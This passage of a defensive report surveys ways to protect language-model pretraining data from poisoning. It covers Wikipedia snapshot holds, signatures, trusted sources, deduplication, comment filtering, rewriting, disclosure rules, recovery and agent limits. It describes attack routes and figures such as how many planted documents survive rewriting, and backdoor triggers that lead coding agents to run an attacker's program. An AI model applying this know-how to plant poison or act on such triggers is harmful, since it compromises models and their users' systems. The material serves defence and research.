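The team's other proposal was to copy the articles, wait, apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, and then publish the snapshot. Of the vandalism they catch, editors revert about half within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a one-day hold would cut what remains by a factor of five. The corrections would have to come from trusted editors because a vandal could otherwise use the wait to delete accurate text.

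Because snapshots appear weeks apart, a day's delay would matter very little, although Wikimedia would have to build the system. Wikipedia already publishes the time of every edit, so developers could already check a snapshot against the following days' edits and drop text that editors soon removed.

Neither remedy helps with a falsehood that no editor notices. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to favour articles that get little attention and languages with few moderators. They also doubt that reviewers would catch changes that look valid to people but affect what a model learns.

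### Signatures and content credentials

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a file and whether it has changed since. Content credentials attach signed information about a media file's origin and any later edits. If the cycling club had signed its photographs, someone who bought its old domain couldn't sign replacements in the club's name.

CISA and its partners recommend content credentials for tracking provenance, but caution that they don't show whether content is true. A propagandist can sign a false article, for example. Signatures would help a developer exclude articles signed by a known propagandist, but the propagandist could switch to new identities.

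The bigger obstacle is that signatures help only where publishers adopt them. A developer who accepted only signed pages would probably lose most of the web. Text extraction also discards most of a page's code, so the developer would have to save the signature and the original page separately.

Some credentials and watermarks mark content as machine-made. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI uses both, has extended them to audio, and plans to add text later. EU rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and a grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Developers could use such marks to find mass-produced pages. But many honest writers also use AI, and attackers can choose software that leaves no mark.

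### Choosing sources and their weights

A developer can limit a corpus to trusted sources, or use less text from the others. Suppose it keeps only one in ten of the pages with reader comments. An attacker who would otherwise have had 250 comments in the corpus can now expect 25. To get back to 250, the attacker would have to try about 1.9 million random pages instead of the 190,000 estimated earlier. That tenfold increase in work might deter a small group but not a government.

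Trusted-source lists work best against websites that an attacker has just set up. They help less when someone abuses a site already on the list. Wikipedia would be on almost any such list, but vandals can edit it, and a respected blog may accept comments from strangers. A domain on the list can also lapse and change hands, so the developer has to keep checking who owns it.

A strict list of trusted sources would also shrink the corpus, since most of a model's pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages. CISA and its partners give inconsistent official guidance on such lists. They advise using only authoritative sources where possible, but they also call judgments about which web domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient".

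Licensed data comes from a known publisher, who can promise in a contract to supply only its own articles and to report later corrections. This keeps out text planted in reader comments and makes it easier to find out what went wrong. Licensing could also bring back some of the independent journalism that open corpora have lost because publishers block crawlers. But licences cost money that small developers may not have, and a publisher can still make mistakes or accept sponsored articles.

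Deduplication takes fewer resources and is already routine. It should remove many copies when a network posts the same article on dozens of sites. It is much less effective against poison with varied wording. Hu and colleagues varied the topics and styles of their poisoned documents, so a search for near-copies would probably have missed most of them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, deduplicating whole documents did not reduce the number of inserted comments that survived, because each comment was on a different page.

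Deduplication can also destroy evidence. If 3,000 new sites post the same praise for a carmaker in one week, the number of copies is a sign of a campaign. A developer who deletes 2,999 of them without recording where they were still has the praise in the dataset, but no longer has the evidence that it came from a campaign.

### Comments, earlier crawls and agreement between sites

Most filters judge a web page as a whole, so a bad comment can enter the corpus along with a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately by quality or date. Removing all comments would keep out the bad ones wherever the software correctly recognizes a comment. It could also deprive a model of useful knowledge, since the best answers on many forums come from users.

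Developers could instead give less weight to pages where visitors can post without an account. About 3.4 percent of crawled pages have comments, and 23 percent of those have an open form. If those shares hold generally, this would affect only about 0.8 percent of crawled pages. However, spammers can create accounts, and some comment systems that look open have moderators.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post and removing repetitive comments. Most pages with comments use WordPress, so safer default settings in that program could protect a large part of the web, but developers can't force owners to change their settings.

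The team also suggests comparing crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as risky. This could expose a domain whose content changed completely after a sale. But the developer would have to keep and match several large crawls, and pages change all the time for legitimate reasons. The comparison would also miss poison that was present from a page's first crawl.

Carlini and colleagues also considered trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them. CISA and its partners now recommend this approach for web-crawled data. The approach is harder to apply to text because a program must recognize when differently worded pages make the same claim, and a backdoor document may make no claim that other sites could confirm.

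The sites must also be independent. Agreement among the Pravda network's dozens of sites, for example, would not confirm a claim. Developers might spot such networks by comparing ownership records, server addresses and publication times. But genuine newspapers also print identical agency reports, so twenty papers carrying the same article may amount to one source.

### Rewriting text with a model

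Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training on them. To test whether this removes poisoned text, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters. They divided the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents tested | What the team looked for afterwards | Share that kept it |
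|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by an exact repetition | 310 | Repeated words | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | 300 | Claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70 percent of cases, but usually without the trigger. A model might still learn to give such answers, but a backdoor needs the trigger and the answer together.

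If these rates held generally, an attacker would need to get about 20,800 gibberish documents to the rewriting step for 250 to survive it, but only about 380 documents containing planted claims. Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against crude backdoors but a weak one against propaganda. The natural cue in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments was ordinary text, so it might survive rewriting better than a strange string, but nobody has reported testing this.

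Graf and colleagues examined only the rewritten text in this test and didn't train models on it. They used one model and one instruction, which was to paraphrase the text, not to check its facts. Asking the model to correct errors might remove more false claims, but it would also make the new corpus depend on which claims that model classifies as false. A backdoor or bias in the rewriting model could spread to millions of documents.

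Rewriting also takes compute, since the model has to read and write every paragraph. A developer who already rewrites text to improve its quality gets the protection with no extra compute. A developer who rewrites only for security would probably do better to start with comments and unfamiliar websites.

### Who loses text to stricter curation

Carlini and colleagues quote an earlier warning that, without careful analysis, filters "are likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". A small community may describe its history on a few personal websites that no newspaper cites. A filter that accepts only established publishers would exclude those sites, and so would one that requires several sites to agree.

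The same rules can do more damage in small languages. State media supply a much larger share of web text in Turkmen than in English, so a Turkmen list of established outlets might consist largely of state outlets. If few independent sites publish in a language, requiring several outlets to agree could remove accurate reports while keeping an official story that every state outlet repeats.

Checks on new material can also exclude accurate reports of recent events. The first report of a dangerous medicine may appear on one hospital's website, and a developer who waits for other sites to confirm it could leave it out of the next corpus. Comparing crawls can cause a similar delay if the developer holds back everything new until the next monthly crawl. A chatbot can partly make up for the delay by searching the web, but that reintroduces the risks of retrieval.

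Looser rules for small languages and new subjects would preserve more text, but these areas also have the least text that could outweigh a false claim with accurate information. Reviewers who know the language or subject could judge individual sources more accurately than a general rule allows, but they are expensive, and few may be available for the smallest languages. At the least, a developer can measure what each filter removes by language and subject before deciding whether to keep the filter.

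### Publishing the recipe

When developers publish their data sources and filtering tools, researchers can audit them by tracing comments through a real pipeline or searching a corpus for propaganda. Attackers can also use this information to see which sources a developer favours and test whether their text passes its filters.

The measured benefit to attackers is small so far, because Graf and colleagues gained almost nothing by using the filters' feedback to revise comments. Knowing which sources a developer favours could help attackers much more.

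A developer could publish the recipe after it has finished collecting the data, when it is too late to poison that corpus. The delay would help less if the developer used the same recipe for the next model. Keeping the recipe secret would stop outsiders from checking the developer's claims about its data, and it would do little against an attacker who floods the web with poisoned pages without knowing which pages anyone will choose.

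Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of dataset versions, similar to those that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Such a log would let two people who download a dataset confirm that its maker gave them the same list of links, captions and hashes. The log would make secret changes easier to detect, but the maker could still publish poisoned data to everyone.

### Official guidance and rules in 2026

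The joint guidance from CISA and its partners, which NSA (2025) announced on 22 May 2025, is advisory. Agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They advise such organisations to:

- check hashes and discard files that fail;
- sign each version of the data and record every change in a database that nobody can quietly edit;
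- use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified;
- ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

A certificate of that kind covers only poison that someone has already found. The agencies accept that nobody can prescribe an exact way to filter web-scale data, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

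The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text gave little protection against a gibberish backdoor, which weakens that recommendation. The agencies also advise treating an abrupt change in a model's performance as a likelier sign of an attack than a gradual one. This could help detect attacks that degrade performance generally, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone supplies the trigger.

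*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It, too, imposes no duties on developers. For web-scale data, NIST recommends that suppliers publish hashes and that users check them, and warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". The March 2025 edition, with minor corrections, is the latest NIST lists.

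The EU's binding rules require every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025).

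Enforcement began quickly. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The companies must now supply the summaries and explain how they follow copyright law. The AI Office also sent requests that day about the security and outside evaluation of models, but the Commission did not name the recipients.

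The summaries mainly serve copyright holders and others who want to know whether a developer used their work. The European Commission asks for the names of crawlers, the period of collection, and the most heavily scraped domains. Small and medium-sized companies can list only the top 5 percent of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. A reader could not tell from any of these items whether the developer had checked the data for poison.

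Provenance records could be useful after an incident. If a developer stopped collecting pages in December 2025, it can't have captured the imitation Wikipedia sites that Russian operators registered in January 2026. A list of domains would help less with comments posted below articles, because it can't show whether the developer collected a particular page or kept its comments.

Open projects such as Olmo and TildeOpen have given the fullest accounts of their curation. The leading commercial developers have disclosed little about how they check pretraining data for poison, so outsiders can't tell how many of the practices described here those companies follow.

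### Recovery after a discovery

A developer who finds poisoned data has to work out which models were trained on it. This is much easier if the developer has kept every version of the corpus, with a record of each document's source and any changes. CISA and its partners recommend storing each altered item as a new entry and tracking which data went into each generation of a model.

The records also have to cover derived data. The Olmo team trained on questions and answers that a model had written from Wikipedia and Reddit. If one of the original pages turned out to contain poison, deleting it would leave the questions and answers based on it in the corpus. The developer would also have to warn anyone who had built a dataset or model from the corpus. LAION could replace its public list of links with a cleaned version, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

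The agencies' clearest emergency instruction is for developers to stop and audit all the data if the signed database fails a security check before training. The check should catch tampering with stored documents, but not poison that was already on a web page when the crawler copied it, because the database stores the page as it was collected.

Once a model has learned from the poison, removing it may require training the model again from the beginning, as Graf and colleagues note. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, but going back to one may save little. Suppose 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions in the corpus. The chance that a copy saved after 1 percent of training has seen none of them is:

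(1 − 0.01)^250 ≈ 8 percent

After 10 percent of training, the model would have seen about 25 poisoned documents. The gibberish backdoor failed even with 100, so the developer might decide to accept the copy from that point, delete the remaining poison and continue training. This would save only a tenth of the original computation. If all the poison arrived in midtraining, however, the developer could go back to the end of pretraining and keep most of the work.

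Training the finished model to stop the known behaviour costs far less than training a replacement on cleaned data. It nearly eliminated one backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But in other studies, a behaviour that had disappeared came back after further training, and traces of a trigger remained inside a model that behaved normally. A developer might use this method as a temporary repair, and return to an older model for risky tasks, while training the replacement.

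Even a replacement dataset can contain poison, because investigators might find every document with a known trigger but miss others from the same attacker. Before training again, they would need to search for related accounts, domains and posting dates, which they can do only if the developer kept those details.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Since no filter is perfect, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does once people are using it. NIST likewise advises treating models as untrusted components and designing software so that a bad output does limited harm. Several kinds of limit could interrupt the harmful command in Hu and colleagues' experiments, which fetched and ran an attacker's program:

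- A sandbox, an isolated environment, keeps the program away from the user's own files.
- Least privilege gives the agent only the access its task requires, so an agent that formats text might have no internet connection.
- An allow-list blocks every command or web address that the owner hasn't approved in advance.
- A person, or a separate classifier, reviews risky commands before they run.

None of these limits requires knowing the trigger. This matters most when the trigger is a natural cue, because removing it from users' requests would also remove information the agent needs.

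These defenses all make an agent slower or less useful. Developers often install new software, so an allow-list strict enough to stop every unknown download would also block much of their normal work. People who have to approve hundreds of commands may stop reading them. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the natural cue produced the harmful command in about 51 percent of attempts. If reviewers caught 95 percent of those commands, about 2.5 percent of attempts would still succeed. Over 32 attempts with the same risk, the chance of at least one success would be about 56 percent. A sandbox would still limit what a command that got past review could reach.

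The limits don't stop a chatbot from repeating a false claim, and a coding agent could write a subtle security flaw without running any suspicious command. The table shows how well each practice protects against each route into a corpus. A dash means little or no protection.

| Practice | Expired domains in image datasets | Edits before a Wikipedia snapshot | Comments on other people's sites | Attacker's own websites | Main cost |
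|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash checks | Stop replacements made after hashing | – | – | – | Loss of harmlessly altered images |
| Random order or a one-day hold | – | Keep out most vandalism that editors notice | – | – | Slightly later release |
| Signed credentials | Expose replacements if the original owner signed | – | – | Identify publishers who sign | Few publishers use them |
| Trusted sources and weighting | Help if the developer notices a new owner | – | Reduce the number included | Keep out unknown sites | Loss of good but little-known sources |
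| Deduplication | – | – | May remove long repeated passages | Removes copied articles | Loss of evidence about campaigns, unless recorded |
| Removing comments | – | – | Closes the route where software recognizes them | – | Loss of useful discussion |
| Comparing versions over time | Can reveal a changed site | Can reveal text that editors soon removed | Can flag new comments | – | Storage, and delays to new material |
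| Agreement among independent sites | Makes an attack need more domains | Can expose unsupported claims | Can expose unsupported claims | Makes an attack need more unrelated sites | Loss of rare or recent facts |
| Rewriting | – | Removes crude poison, but keeps most claims | Removes crude poison, but keeps most claims | Removes crude poison, but keeps most claims | Computing, and possible new errors |
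| Limits on agents | – | Reduce harm from planted commands | Reduce harm from planted commands | Reduce harm from planted commands | Slower, less useful agents |
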